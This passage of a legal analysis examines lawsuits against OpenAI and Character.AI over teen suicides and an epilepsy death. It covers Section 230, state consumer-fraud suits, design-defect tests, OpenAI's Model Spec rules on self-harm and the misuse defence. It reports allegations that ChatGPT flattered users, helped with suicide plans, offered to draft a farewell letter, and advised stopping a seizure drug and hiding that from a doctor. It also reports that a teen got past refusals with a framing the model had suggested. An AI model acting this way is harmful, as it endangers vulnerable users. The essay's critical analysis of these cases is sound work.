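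Plaintiffs can answer that a tendency to agree does not favour any particular idea. A sycophantic model will tell one user that he is right to stop taking his medication and another that she is right to continue. A court that required the company to correct this would not be suppressing an opinion about medication, because the model's answer depends on what the user already thinks. Also, no one at the company chose the model's words or read them before the user did, which is close to Barrett's point about using AI to determine what is hateful.

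One way to tell whether a complaint is about a chatbot's design or its words is to reverse the user's opinion and see whether the complaint still makes sense. "The model endorses whatever the user believes" still does, so this test classes sycophancy as design, which seems right. "The character asked a boy to promise it his loyalty" is about what one message meant, and there would be nothing to complain of if the message had been different.

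Plaintiffs who sue over the chatbot's design have a harder case to prove, because they can't establish a tendency from a single chat log. A family that sues over the words themselves can prove with the log alone that the chatbot wrote them, but has to overcome a First Amendment defense.

### Section 230 and who wrote the reply

A company might also rely on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. If a Facebook user defames a neighbour in a post, the neighbour can generally sue the user but not Facebook. Under the law, anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information counts as its provider. Whether Section 230 protects chatbot companies is disputed because it is unclear who, other than the company, provided the chatbot's reply.

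The companies' best argument is that a chatbot's words come from many other people. The user wrote the prompts, and a great many people wrote the text the model was trained on. On Character.AI, another user may have written the character's name and description. A search engine does not become the author of a web page by showing an extract from it, and a chatbot's reply could be seen as a more elaborate arrangement of other people's material.

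The plaintiffs can reply that none of those people wrote the sentence that reached the user. Other people's contributions don't help the company much, because partial responsibility is enough to make it a provider. Garcia alleged that even the characters users create rely mainly on Character.AI's own programming and training data. The plaintiffs seem to have the better argument when a model composes a new reply to a person in distress. The companies' argument is stronger when the model repeats a web page almost word for word, but most of these suits are not about that.

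The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida did not discuss Section 230 in Garcia. The defendants based their speech argument on users' right to receive the chatbot's output, so they did not have to say whose speech it was. A company that relies on Section 230 has to argue that someone else provided the information.

Section 230 and the First Amendment are little use as defences against a claim about advertising. Section 230 does not cover a company's advertisements because they are its own statements, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising.

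### What the state attorneys general have to prove

That may be one reason the states have emphasized marketing so heavily. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) in Law360, the eight suits allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. In such a claim, the design matters mainly because it would make the marketing false.

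To win its consumer fraud claim against OpenAI, Iowa would have to show that the company's statements or omissions were deceptive, but not that ChatGPT harmed anyone. The state's petition accuses OpenAI of violating Iowa's consumer fraud law and of failing to give proper warnings or restrict how people, especially minors, use ChatGPT, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). That law, the Iowa Legislature's *Iowa Code 2021, Section 714.16* (2021), bans deception in connection with a sale or advertisement "whether or not a person has in fact been misled, deceived, or damaged".

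Iowa has used the same law against TikTok, in a suit that focused on what the company said about its app. The Iowa District Court for Polk County's *Ruling on Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* (2024) refused to dismiss the case but denied the state a temporary injunction. An attorney general may defeat a motion to dismiss quite easily and still wait a long time for any change to the product.

Florida's case is more mixed. Its *Complaint* contains ten counts, and they require different things.

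| Florida's claim | What the state has to show |
|---|---|
| Deceptive practices | A statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment |
| Unfair practices | Conduct that offends public policy and is unethical or substantially injures consumers |
| Unconscionable practices | Consumers had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favoured the company |
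| Unfair collection of children's data | The company gathered data from under-13s without proper notice or a parent's consent |
| Negligence and gross negligence | Carelessness that caused harm to the state or its citizens |
| Strict liability for design and for failure to warn | A defect or missing warning that caused injury |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | False statements about safety on which consumers relied and which led to harm |
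| Public nuisance | Harm to public health or an annoyance to the community |

None of these counts depends on proof that ChatGPT caused one particular death. The deceptive practices count is the closest to a pure marketing claim, because its test is whether a reasonable consumer would probably be misled. The negligence and strict liability counts require proof that OpenAI's conduct or product caused injury. Under those counts, Florida alleges that ChatGPT has led to deaths in the state, but also to mental harm, cognitive decline and behavioural addiction. In principle, it could win on one of these other injuries without proving that ChatGPT led to any of the deaths. It would still face a causal dispute similar to the one in the families' cases, because teenagers become anxious or dependent for many reasons.

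The money at stake also depends on the type of claim. Florida seeks up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its trade practices law, and "wilful" includes conduct the company should have known was unfair or deceptive. The state alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in Florida are under 13. It is uncertain how a court would count violations, but if it counted just 10,000 of those users as one violation each, the maximum penalty would be $100 million, without proof that any of them had hurt themselves.

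Some of the states' other demands would make individual harm relevant again. CNA's *Eight US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* reports that the eight states also allege a public nuisance and seek damages. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they want the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. Calculating those profits would presumably require identifying which users ChatGPT harmed, and the company could then point to each user's history. An order to change how ChatGPT works would not require identifying those users.

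The attorneys general still use individual deaths to make their case. Florida cites Adam Raine's death as an example of the danger to minors, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, and Iowa cites suits by parents who blame ChatGPT for their children's deaths. The states are mostly repeating allegations that the families have yet to prove, so citing the same few deaths in nine state suits adds no evidence about what happened to the children.

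OpenAI's public replies suggest that it sees the difference between the two kinds of suit. Against the Raines, it points to Adam's earlier troubles and his alleged misuse of ChatGPT. Its reply to Florida, which appears in Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026), described an age prediction tool, a more protective default for users whose age is uncertain, and tools for parents. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that a spokesperson gave a similar list after the eight suits. These are press statements, not legal defences, but the emphasis makes sense because a user's history of depression doesn't answer the charge that an advertisement misled parents. Evidence that the safeguards work would be a good answer, at least for advertisements that ran after OpenAI introduced them.

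Florida's deception claim also covers some of ChatGPT's own words. The state alleges that ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language falsely represents it as having human characteristics. The same language could support a design claim, as human mannerisms did in Garcia, or lead to a free speech defence. So a state that sues over marketing may still have to separate design from words, though less so when it relies on what the company itself published.

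Florida quotes one such statement, that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". OpenAI could argue that this is accurate because nearly all teenagers use ChatGPT without coming to harm. But a parent would probably take it to cover a teenager in crisis, just as a buyer expects a smoke alarm to work in a fire, however rare fires are. On that reading, the state would need evidence of how ChatGPT responds when a teenager writes about suicide, and it could get much of that by testing the model.

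## Testing whether the design was defective

California gives a family two ways to prove that a product's design was defective, and the Raines' *First Amended Complaint* uses both. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective unless its benefits outweigh its risks. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that a court applying the second test considers whether a safer design was feasible and available and what it would have cost.

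### Who has to prove what

The California Supreme Court set out both tests in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a construction loader accident. Under the consumer expectations test, the plaintiff has to prove that the product was less safe than consumers would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff has to prove that the design helped cause the injury, and the company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court put that burden on the company because the company has most of the evidence about its design choices.

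This rule suits the chatbot cases because OpenAI knows what it tested and rejected, and the families don't. But the burden of proof moves to the company only after the families have proved causation, so they still have to argue over the user's earlier troubles.

The same court limited the consumer expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). A driver hurt her ankles when part of her Camaro gave way in a collision. The court thought that ordinary drivers have no clear idea how a car should hold up in that kind of crash, so the jury should have weighed risks and benefits instead. It kept the consumer expectations test for failures that people can judge from everyday experience, such as a car that explodes while stopped at a traffic light. Under that test, experts may not tell the jury what an ordinary consumer expects.

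A chatbot is at least as complicated as a car, but that complexity does not determine which test applies. The Raines argue that no reasonable consumer would expect a chatbot to become a minor's trusted confidant and then give him detailed instructions for suicide. That claim is close to the exploding car example, because a juror can judge it without an engineer's help. It is much less clear that ordinary people have any minimum expectation about how a chatbot's memory should work, so a claim about memory probably belongs under the risk-benefit test.

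Both tests apply only to products, and California's trial judges disagree about whether software counts. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a suit over social media addiction, the judge dismissed the product claims before trial. She treated the platforms as services and thought people's use of them varied too much for either test to work. The jury still found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026. In *Neville v. Snap*, a suit over fentanyl that minors bought through Snapchat, another judge let the product claims continue. SCOCAblog, which favours treating platforms as products, argues against the K.G.M. ruling that all users get the same design even though they see different content.

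That answer partly works for chatbots too, because everyone who uses a given version talks to the same trained model, even though no two conversations match. If the judge in the coordinated ChatGPT cases follows *K.G.M.* anyway, the families could still sue for negligent design, but they would lose the advantage on the burden of proof that they would have under *Barker*.

### The features the plaintiffs blame

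According to the petition attached to the San Francisco Superior Court order, all eight original suits blame users' dependence on ChatGPT on features including persistent memory, a human-like manner, sycophancy and pressure to continue the conversation. The Raines also blame the lack of an automatic cut-off. Garcia gave the Senate nearly the same list for Character.AI. But the same two legal groups brought her case and most of the others, so the similarity may reflect shared drafting as much as separate discoveries of the same fault.

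The Raines want mandatory age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). They are less specific about what should replace the other features, so some of the alternatives below are the obvious ones.

| Feature | Harm alleged | Safer alternative | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
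| Persistent memory | Replies feel personal and deepen dependence | Memory off by default, at least for minors | They have to repeat themselves, and warning signs from earlier chats are lost |
| Human-like manner | Users mistake generated text for care | A plainer style and reminders that the chatbot is not human | Less comfort and enjoyment |
| Sycophancy | The model endorses despair or delusion | Training that rewards honest disagreement | Small, except for people who like the flattery |
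| Prompts to keep talking | Longer sessions and less contact with other people | Fewer closing offers, and reminders to take a break | Less useful follow-up in tutoring and similar work |
| No cut-off | Dangerous conversations continue | An automatic end after a self-harm flag | Interruptions for people who are safe, and a lost listener for some who are not |

OpenAI turned the memory feature on by default, and Adam left it on. The Raines' lawyers say that the system used what it stored to build a psychiatric profile of him and keep him engaged, and that it ignored the accumulated evidence of his suicidal intent. Both could be true, but removing memory would have made that evidence harder to accumulate. A company could keep the stored information for detecting danger while preventing the model from using it to sound intimate, though many users would dislike a chatbot that remembers them only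 to monitor them.

The *First Amended Complaint* cites an open letter of September 2025 in which clinicians proposed an alternative to ChatGPT's human-like manner. They wrote that when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT should immediately say that it is not human and direct the person to someone they trust or to a crisis line. A month later, Sam Altman described a drawback of such caution, writing that OpenAI's restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". That is relevant to the benefit side of the test, but he gave no figures, and a jury might not put much weight on enjoyment when the risk is a child's death.

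Sycophancy is the hardest of the five features to defend, because a user gains little from a model that agrees with him when he is wrong. OpenAI seems to have found an alternative. In August 2025 it said that its newer model, GPT-5, had made significant progress in reducing sycophancy and emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous" is weaker evidence for the Raines' lawyers. OpenAI published it at the end of April 2025 to explain why it was withdrawing an update released after Adam's death. The admission shows that training can make a model too agreeable, but it does not describe the version Adam used.

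The lawyers' evidence that the model prompted Adam to keep talking includes replies that ended with an offer to listen. The February edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, has an example of a good response to someone asking about suicide. The response refuses, gives a crisis number and ends with the same kind of offer. So the offers were probably deliberate, as the lawyers say. An offer to listen is harmless after a proper refusal but dangerous after a reply that helps with a suicide plan. Adam's log cannot show whether OpenAI wanted the offers in order to lengthen sessions, but the company's internal records might.

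OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a milder remedy, which is to remind users to take a break during very long sessions. Such a reminder barely inconveniences users, but it would probably do little for someone who regards the chatbot as his closest friend.

### Four places where the fault can lie

People talk about "ChatGPT" as one thing, but a reply depends on several parts that different teams can change separately.

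| Part | What it does | Evidence of a fault there |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Writes the reply | Replies break the written rules in many similar conversations |
| Written rules | Guide the people who train the model | A dangerous reply complies with the rules |
| Classifier | Scores messages for danger | A dangerous message gets a low score |
| Response to a flag | Determines what happens after a high score | A message gets a high score and nothing happens |

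A design fault is a disposition of the model only if it lies in the trained model itself. Three of the five features meet that test: the human-like manner, the sycophancy and the closing offers. Memory is software that changes what the model receives, and the missing cut-off is a decision about how to handle flags.

The families might win without proving anything about the model's tendencies. Suppose that OpenAI's classifier scored 23 of Adam's messages above 90% as he wrote them, as the lawyers allege, and that the company had chosen not to act on such scores. A jury could find that choice defective even if the model usually responded well. Conversely, a model with a dangerous tendency might harm very few people if a good cut-off ended risky conversations.

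OpenAI has described a less direct connection between its Model Spec and ChatGPT's behavior than the Raines' lawyers do. The lawyers call the Spec "akin to the biological imperative" and write as though OpenAI programmed its sentences into ChatGPT. In *Introducing the Model Spec*, published in May 2024, OpenAI said it intended the document as guidance for people working on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The first draft, *Model Spec* (2024), added that the company had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts of it came from documents already in use. A later OpenAI post, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, called the Spec descriptive in many ways but also a target.

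A model can therefore break a rule that its maker meant it to follow. It can also learn a habit that nobody specified, because the people rating its replies preferred the ones that showed it.

### Did OpenAI loosen its rules on self-harm?

The Raines amended their complaint on 22 October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had weakened its self-harm protocols before Adam died, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) reported. The family's *News Alert* (2025) describes this as a change in legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. Anyone can check the allegation against the wording of the three documents it covers.

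| Date | What the family's lawyers allege | Relevant wording |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm |
| 8 May 2024 | OpenAI dropped the refusal rule five days before launching GPT-4o | The assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", but "should not change or quit the conversation" |
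| 12 February 2025 | OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and merely urged caution | The assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and should "never change or quit the conversation" |

The lawyers overstate how much the first rule prohibited. A person who writes that he feels suicidal is not obviously asking for content that promotes or depicts self-harm, so the 2022 wording did not clearly forbid every conversation on the subject. It did require the model to refuse a broader class of requests than the later editions list.

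They also make too much of OpenAI moving the self-harm ban in February 2025. The 2024 draft put the ban beside the one on instructions for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 edition put it under the heading "Take extra care in risky situations", which sounds gentler. But OpenAI marked the ban as "Platform", the highest level of authority, so neither users nor businesses that build on the model could override it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the new edition, lists the ban in the same group as the rule on creators' rights. The *News Alert* wrongly claims that OpenAI downgraded the ban to advice to "take care". The *First Amended Complaint* is more careful and quotes the ban, but calls it ineffective.

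The lawyers' best argument concerns the instruction to stay in the conversation. Jay Edelson, who represents the family, told TIME that the rules contradicted each other because ChatGPT had to keep talking without enabling self-harm. The rules are logically compatible, since a crisis counsellor can refuse to discuss methods and keep listening. The 2024 draft also made the ban on enabling self-harm a fixed rule and the instruction to stay a default, so the ban should have taken priority in any conflict. Still, telling the model never to leave exposes users to the higher risk of failure in long conversations, and the company would have to show that the benefit to the people the model comforted justified that risk.

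In another charge, the lawyers mix up two parts of the document. They allege that the rules forbade ChatGPT to ask what users intended, which kept it from finding out whether a request concerned suicide. In the February 2025 edition, that restriction is in the section on illicit behaviour, separate from the self-harm ban. The 2024 draft instructed the model to ask clarifying questions when a request was very unclear.

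The lawyers then try to trace one of the worst replies, the offer to help Adam write a farewell letter, to the 2025 guidance on mental health. They say the reply acknowledged his feelings, reassured him and kept him talking, as the guidance required. But the same guidance told the model to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior", and it is hard to see how anyone could offer that help without enabling a suicide. If the extract is accurate, the model broke OpenAI's rules, so a fault in the trained model is more likely than one in the text of the rules.

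That weakens the charge of intentional misconduct more than it weakens the design defect claim, because strict liability does not require bad intent. It may also suggest a manufacturing defect claim. *Barker* describes such a defect partly as a departure from the result the maker intended, and a model that breaks its maker's published rules arguably fits. The Raines have not pleaded a manufacturing defect, perhaps because the fault would be in every copy, and people usually call that a design defect.

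The dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because publishing a new edition on 12 February did not by itself change the model Adam was using. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o on similar guidance earlier, later or only in part. The company's training records would show when and to what extent it did.

OpenAI declined to discuss the specifics of the allegation and said that it continuously refines its systems, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the February edition, gave customizability, transparency and intellectual freedom as the edition's aims and said that guardrails against real harm remained. Those aims might explain why the company wanted fewer refusals on controversial topics, but not why the model should never leave a conversation with a suicidal teenager.

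### The Wan case and the comparison with copyright

The parents of Bowen Wan, the woman with epilepsy who died in February 2026 after stopping her medication, also rely on the Model Spec. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule that took her off the drug in about 25 days, and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed the falling dose. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their claim that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. On design, they argue that OpenAI treated copyright as a firm limit and medical advice as a softer one. IBTimes UK quotes the complaint as saying that "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed."

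At least in the February 2025 edition, the two rules did differ in rank. Copyright was a platform rule, while the rule against giving advice that a licensed professional should give was one step down, at the "Developer" level. OpenAI ranks a developer's instructions above a user's, so IBTimes UK's reading that users could override the medical rule is doubtful. The lower rank would let a business change the rule, which is sensible to allow because a hospital might want software that gives doctors definite answers. OpenAI published a new edition on 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), so the family's lawyers will need the wording in force when Wan was asking.

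Ranking the rule higher might not have saved her, however. It already required the model to give information without definitive advice. In the rule's example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. The good reply explains the likely causes and when to see a doctor, while the bad one just gives a diagnosis. A personal schedule for stopping a seizure drug breaks that rule at any rank. A platform rule also prohibited advice that could cause immediate physical harm if wrong. OpenAI could argue that this rule covered her case, but then it would have to explain why the model didn't follow it.

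The comparison with copyright, which the Raines also make, proves that OpenAI can make a model refuse, but not that the company can recognise every dangerous medical question as easily as a request for the full text of a book. One message is usually enough to identify a request for a book, while whether it is safe to discuss a lower dose depends on the drug, the patient and what her doctor has already told her.

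How much a refusal would hurt users depends on how broad it is. By OpenAI's count, more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. If it refused all questions about prescription drugs, it would turn away people who want to know whether two medicines are safe together. If it refused only to write schedules for stopping a drug without a prescriber, it would turn away far fewer people, though some of them may be unable to afford a doctor. A rule against advising patients to hide things from their doctors would deprive users of almost nothing. That rule is the family's strongest alternative design, and it addresses the allegation that is hardest to excuse.

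OpenAI's spokesperson called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and pointed out that Wan used a model the company has since discontinued. The family has not yet proved its allegations, but discontinuing the model does not answer the claim that it was defective while she was using it.

### What a cut-off would cost

The Raines support their case for ending dangerous conversations with OpenAI's own documentation, which they say credits its moderation tool with up to 99.8% accuracy in detecting self-harm content. Even at that accuracy, the company could easily be wrong about most of the people it cut off, because dangerous conversations are rare.

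In a hypothetical group of 1,000,000 users, 1,500 (0.15%) are at risk of suicide. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* gives 0.15% as the top of its range for the share of weekly users who have mental health-related conversations. A hypothetical detector flags 90% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and 1% of everyone else (its false positive rate).

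| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12% of the flagged users are at risk (1,350 ÷ 11,335). An automatic cut-off would end the conversations of more than seven safe people for every at-risk person it flagged, and it would still miss 150 people at risk. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that never flagged anyone would be right about 998,500 of the million users (99.85%), slightly better than the figure in the complaint.

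OpenAI could fairly use these numbers against a rule that ended every flagged conversation. The plaintiffs' petition gives ChatGPT 700 million weekly users as of August 2025. At that scale, the same rates would produce almost seven million false alarms. But the numbers do not defeat every response to a flag, because the responses differ greatly in what a mistake costs. Using a flag is worthwhile if:

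benefit to a person at risk × 1,350 > cost to a person not at risk × 9,985

So the average benefit has to be at least 7.4 times the average burden. Showing a helpline number probably passes, since a novelist who sees one by mistake loses only a second or two. Withholding details about suicide methods probably passes as well, although it will annoy some nurses and researchers. Having a trained person read the conversation reduces the user's privacy and takes a great deal of staff time. Alerting a parent could save a child's life, but it could also make things worse for a child who is suicidal because of what happens at home.

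Ending the conversation may not help even the 1,350 people whom the detector flagged correctly. Some of them would turn to a friend or a crisis line, but others would open a new chat or be left alone at the worst moment. There seems to be no good evidence on whether the benefit outweighs the harm. If the average benefit to people at risk is zero or negative, the cut-off fails the test even with a perfect detector.

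The company could also reserve the severe responses for stronger signals. Suppose that a stricter threshold catches only 60% of the people at risk but wrongly flags just 0.05% of the others. It would flag 900 people correctly and 499 wrongly, so about 64% of the flags would be right, at the price of missing 600 people. Repeated flags may help too. One high score could come from a song lyric, whereas 23 of them over several months are much harder to explain away. (A novelist working on a book about suicide might collect 23 as well, so repetition does not remove every error.)

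The best version of the Raines' proposal would therefore grade the response, so that a weak flag brings up a helpline and a long run of strong flags brings in a person. Under the risk-benefit test, OpenAI would have to defend what it did with Adam's flags against that alternative, and it would not be enough to show that the bluntest cut-off would have been a mistake.

### What the later changes prove

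The companies have since adopted some of what the plaintiffs wanted. OpenAI introduced parental controls in the weeks after the Raines sued. In their amended complaint, the Raines call these controls superficial because parents have to find them and turn them on, and cite a Washington Post reporter who got round them within minutes. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, and did so the next month. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026.

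OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* announced that the company would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. Clinicians who rated the models' replies about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesired ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, according to Becker's Behavioral Health.

These changes vary in how strongly they suggest that a safer design was feasible earlier. Parental controls and age limits do not need a better language model, so if OpenAI could build the controls within weeks of a lawsuit in 2025, it could probably have built them before Adam started using ChatGPT. GPT-5 is weaker evidence, because the company may not have known how to train such a model when it released GPT-4o in May 2024. Withdrawing GPT-4o was easy once OpenAI had a replacement. Character.AI's limit proves that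 the company could do without the feature for minors, but it also shows how much usefulness a safe design can sacrifice, because it removed the main thing the app offered them.

Whether a jury hears about any of this depends on the court and the claim. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence, on the theory that companies might hesitate to fix a danger if the fix could be used against them in court. But the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the bar does not cover strict liability, reasoning that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a defect in place and risk many more lawsuits. The families in the coordinated ChatGPT cases could therefore use the later changes to prove a design defect. If the judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product and leaves them only a negligence claim, they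 could not use those changes to prove fault.

Federal courts are stricter because Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars using later safety measures to prove a defect or the need for a warning, as well as negligence. A judge may admit them for another purpose, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that. A company can often keep the evidence out by conceding that the precaution was feasible and arguing only that it had good reasons not to take it.

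Both rules concern measures that a company takes after the injury, so they can apply to a change in one case but not in another. GPT-5 came out four months after Adam Raine died and six months before Bowen Wan did. The Raines would have to overcome these rules to use it as evidence, while Wan's parents could use it freely to show what OpenAI already knew how to build. But OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o one day after Wan's death, so the rules would apply to that change in her parents' case.

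## Testing the misuse defence

Even if a jury finds that a chatbot's design was defective, the company can raise the misuse defence, which claims that the harm came from a use the company forbade or could not foresee. A forbidden use is very different from an unforeseeable one, since companies often forbid a use because they expect people to try it.

### OpenAI's argument against the Raines

In its answer, OpenAI cites the rules that ChatGPT's users accept. Users under 18 need the consent of a parent or guardian, and nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypass its protective measures. Under a "Limitation of liability" clause, users also agree to use it at their own risk and not to rely on its output as their only source of facts. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, an NBC News article reposted by 1001rss, lists these rules. OpenAI concludes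 that if Adam Raine's death had any "cause", it was at least partly his own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

In *OpenAI Says Boy’s Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong*, Tangermann writes that Adam broke the terms by using ChatGPT while underage. This is slightly inaccurate, because at 16 he could use it with a parent's consent. OpenAI therefore has to show what his parents knew and agreed to, as well as his age.

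OpenAI's list of misuses is probably boilerplate. Defence lawyers tend to plead every defence they might want later, and a template for California answers, Ezel's *Product Liability Answer and Affirmative Defenses*, covers use that was "unintended, unforeseeable, contrary to the Product's label". The listed misuses also differ in legal effect. An unforeseeable use can defeat a strict liability claim completely, while a merely unauthorised or improper use can usually only reduce the damages.

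The Raines reply that Adam used ChatGPT as OpenAI designed it to be used. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, he started using it for schoolwork, like millions of other teenagers, and it drew him into saying more until he was confiding in it about death. The complaint calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". Tangermann reports that Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, accused OpenAI of blaming Adam for engaging with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The family also alleges that Adam got round ChatGPT's refusals with a framing that ChatGPT had suggested.

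### Could OpenAI foresee the use?

In California, a product has to withstand some misuse. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, the jury instruction for the consumer expectations test, covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. A furniture maker knows that people stand on chairs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective even if it is labelled "Do not stand."

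The plaintiff has to produce some evidence that the use was foreseeable, and then the company has to prove misuse. CLM's *California Product Liability Resources*, a reference guide for lawyers, quotes the state's jury instruction on this defence, CACI 1245. Under that instruction, the misuse must have been "so highly extraordinary" that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it.

Conversations about suicide fall far short of that standard. OpenAI had rules on self-harm from 2022 and a classifier to detect it. The ban on bypassing safeguards doesn't help the company either, because it suggests that OpenAI expected users to try. OpenAI has a better argument if it claims, more narrowly, that it could foresee some users evading a refusal but not a 16-year-old doing so repeatedly over months. But courts usually ask whether a company could foresee the general kind of event, not its details,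 so this argument probably fails too.

The traditional defence also assumes that the maker has lost control of the product. CLM describes the complete version as covering abuse or alteration after the product "left the manufacturer's hands". A company that sells a lathe can't see what the buyer does with it in his workshop. ChatGPT never leaves OpenAI's hands in that sense, because the company's computers produce every reply and can score every message. OpenAI can fairly say that no employee was reading along, but it chose what its automated systems would do in the employee's place. (The defence would be stronger for a model that people download and alter themselves.)

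Adam's age was also fairly easy to guess from his messages. According to the complaint, he asked about geometry, Spanish verbs and, in October 2024, California's rules for teen drivers. A parent or teacher could have asked any one of these questions, but together they pointed to a teenager. OpenAI can hardly argue that a minor's use was unforeseeable if his messages revealed his age.

### Was misuse the only cause?

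Under *Campbell v. Southern Pacific* (1978), even unforeseeable misuse defeats a strict liability claim only if it was the sole cause of the harm. If it was one of several causes, it can reduce the damages but does not end the case.

Courts are often reluctant to find a sole cause. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* (2024) quote *Torres v. Xomox* (1996), which concerned a fatal workplace accident. Nobody would have needed to remove a bracket if someone had not modified it, but the court refused to call the modification the sole cause because, among other things, the victim had not worn protective clothing and his employer had broken safety rules. The notes also quote *Chavez v. Glock* (2012), in which the plaintiff may have committed a crime by storing a pistol carelessly. The court held that even this would not automatically clear the companies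 of liability for a defect in the gun, and left the jury to decide his share of the blame.

The leading case on a user's own fault in strict liability is the Supreme Court of California's *Daly v. General Motors Corp* (1978). Kirk Daly hit a metal fence on a freeway in 1970. His Opel spun, the driver's door flew open, and he fell out and died of head injuries. Both sides agreed that he would probably have suffered only minor injuries if he had stayed in the car. His family blamed the door latch. The defendants showed that he had neither fastened his seat belt nor locked the door, although the owner's manual warned drivers to do both, and they offered evidence that he was drunk. The jury found for the defendants.

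The court reversed the verdict because the jurors may have rejected the claim entirely on the grounds that Daly was careless. For later trials, it extended comparative fault to strict liability. The jury divides responsibility by percentage and the damages are reduced by the injured person's share, so a user who was 90% to blame could still recover some damages.

Daly's case resembles the Raines'. The warnings in the manual are like OpenAI's terms, and the unfastened seat belt is like a helpline number the user ignored. The latch did not cause the crash, but it allegedly made a survivable crash fatal. The Raines make roughly the same claim about ChatGPT's effect on their son's distress.

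Parts of the opinion also help OpenAI. The Supreme Court of California held that jurors should judge a design as a whole, including its safety features, so OpenAI can present ChatGPT's referrals to sources of help as part of the design. The court also stressed that strict liability is not "absolute liability", meaning that a company does not have to insure everyone who uses its product.

The bypass can explain only ChatGPT's replies to disguised requests, so the chat log can show how much the bypass accounts for. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, Adam admitted the real purpose of a question in his last conversation, and ChatGPT replied, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it." ChatGPT also offered to draft a farewell letter after he had told it how he didn't want his parents to interpret his suicide. If these extracts are accurate, ChatGPT gave some of its worst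 replies when Adam was being candid, so misuse can hardly have been the sole cause.

### What the terms of use can do

OpenAI's terms are weak as a contract that limits what the company owes, but they may have some value as evidence that it warned the user. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* therefore goes a little too far in treating it as unbelievable that OpenAI would rest any part of its defence on a breach of those terms.

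One difficulty with the contract is that Adam was a minor. Section 6710 of California's Family Code lets a minor cancel most contracts before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If the minor dies in that period, their heirs or personal representative can cancel instead. OpenAI's position is also awkward because it argues that Adam had no permission to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent, yet holds him to terms that he would have accepted without that consent.

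The terms would bind an adult more firmly, but they would still be a poor defence to strict liability. The court explained in *Daly* that strict liability does not depend on an agreement between the maker and the user. Judges created it partly because sellers could escape older warranty claims with an adequate disclaimer, and letting a disclaimer defeat strict liability would restore that problem.

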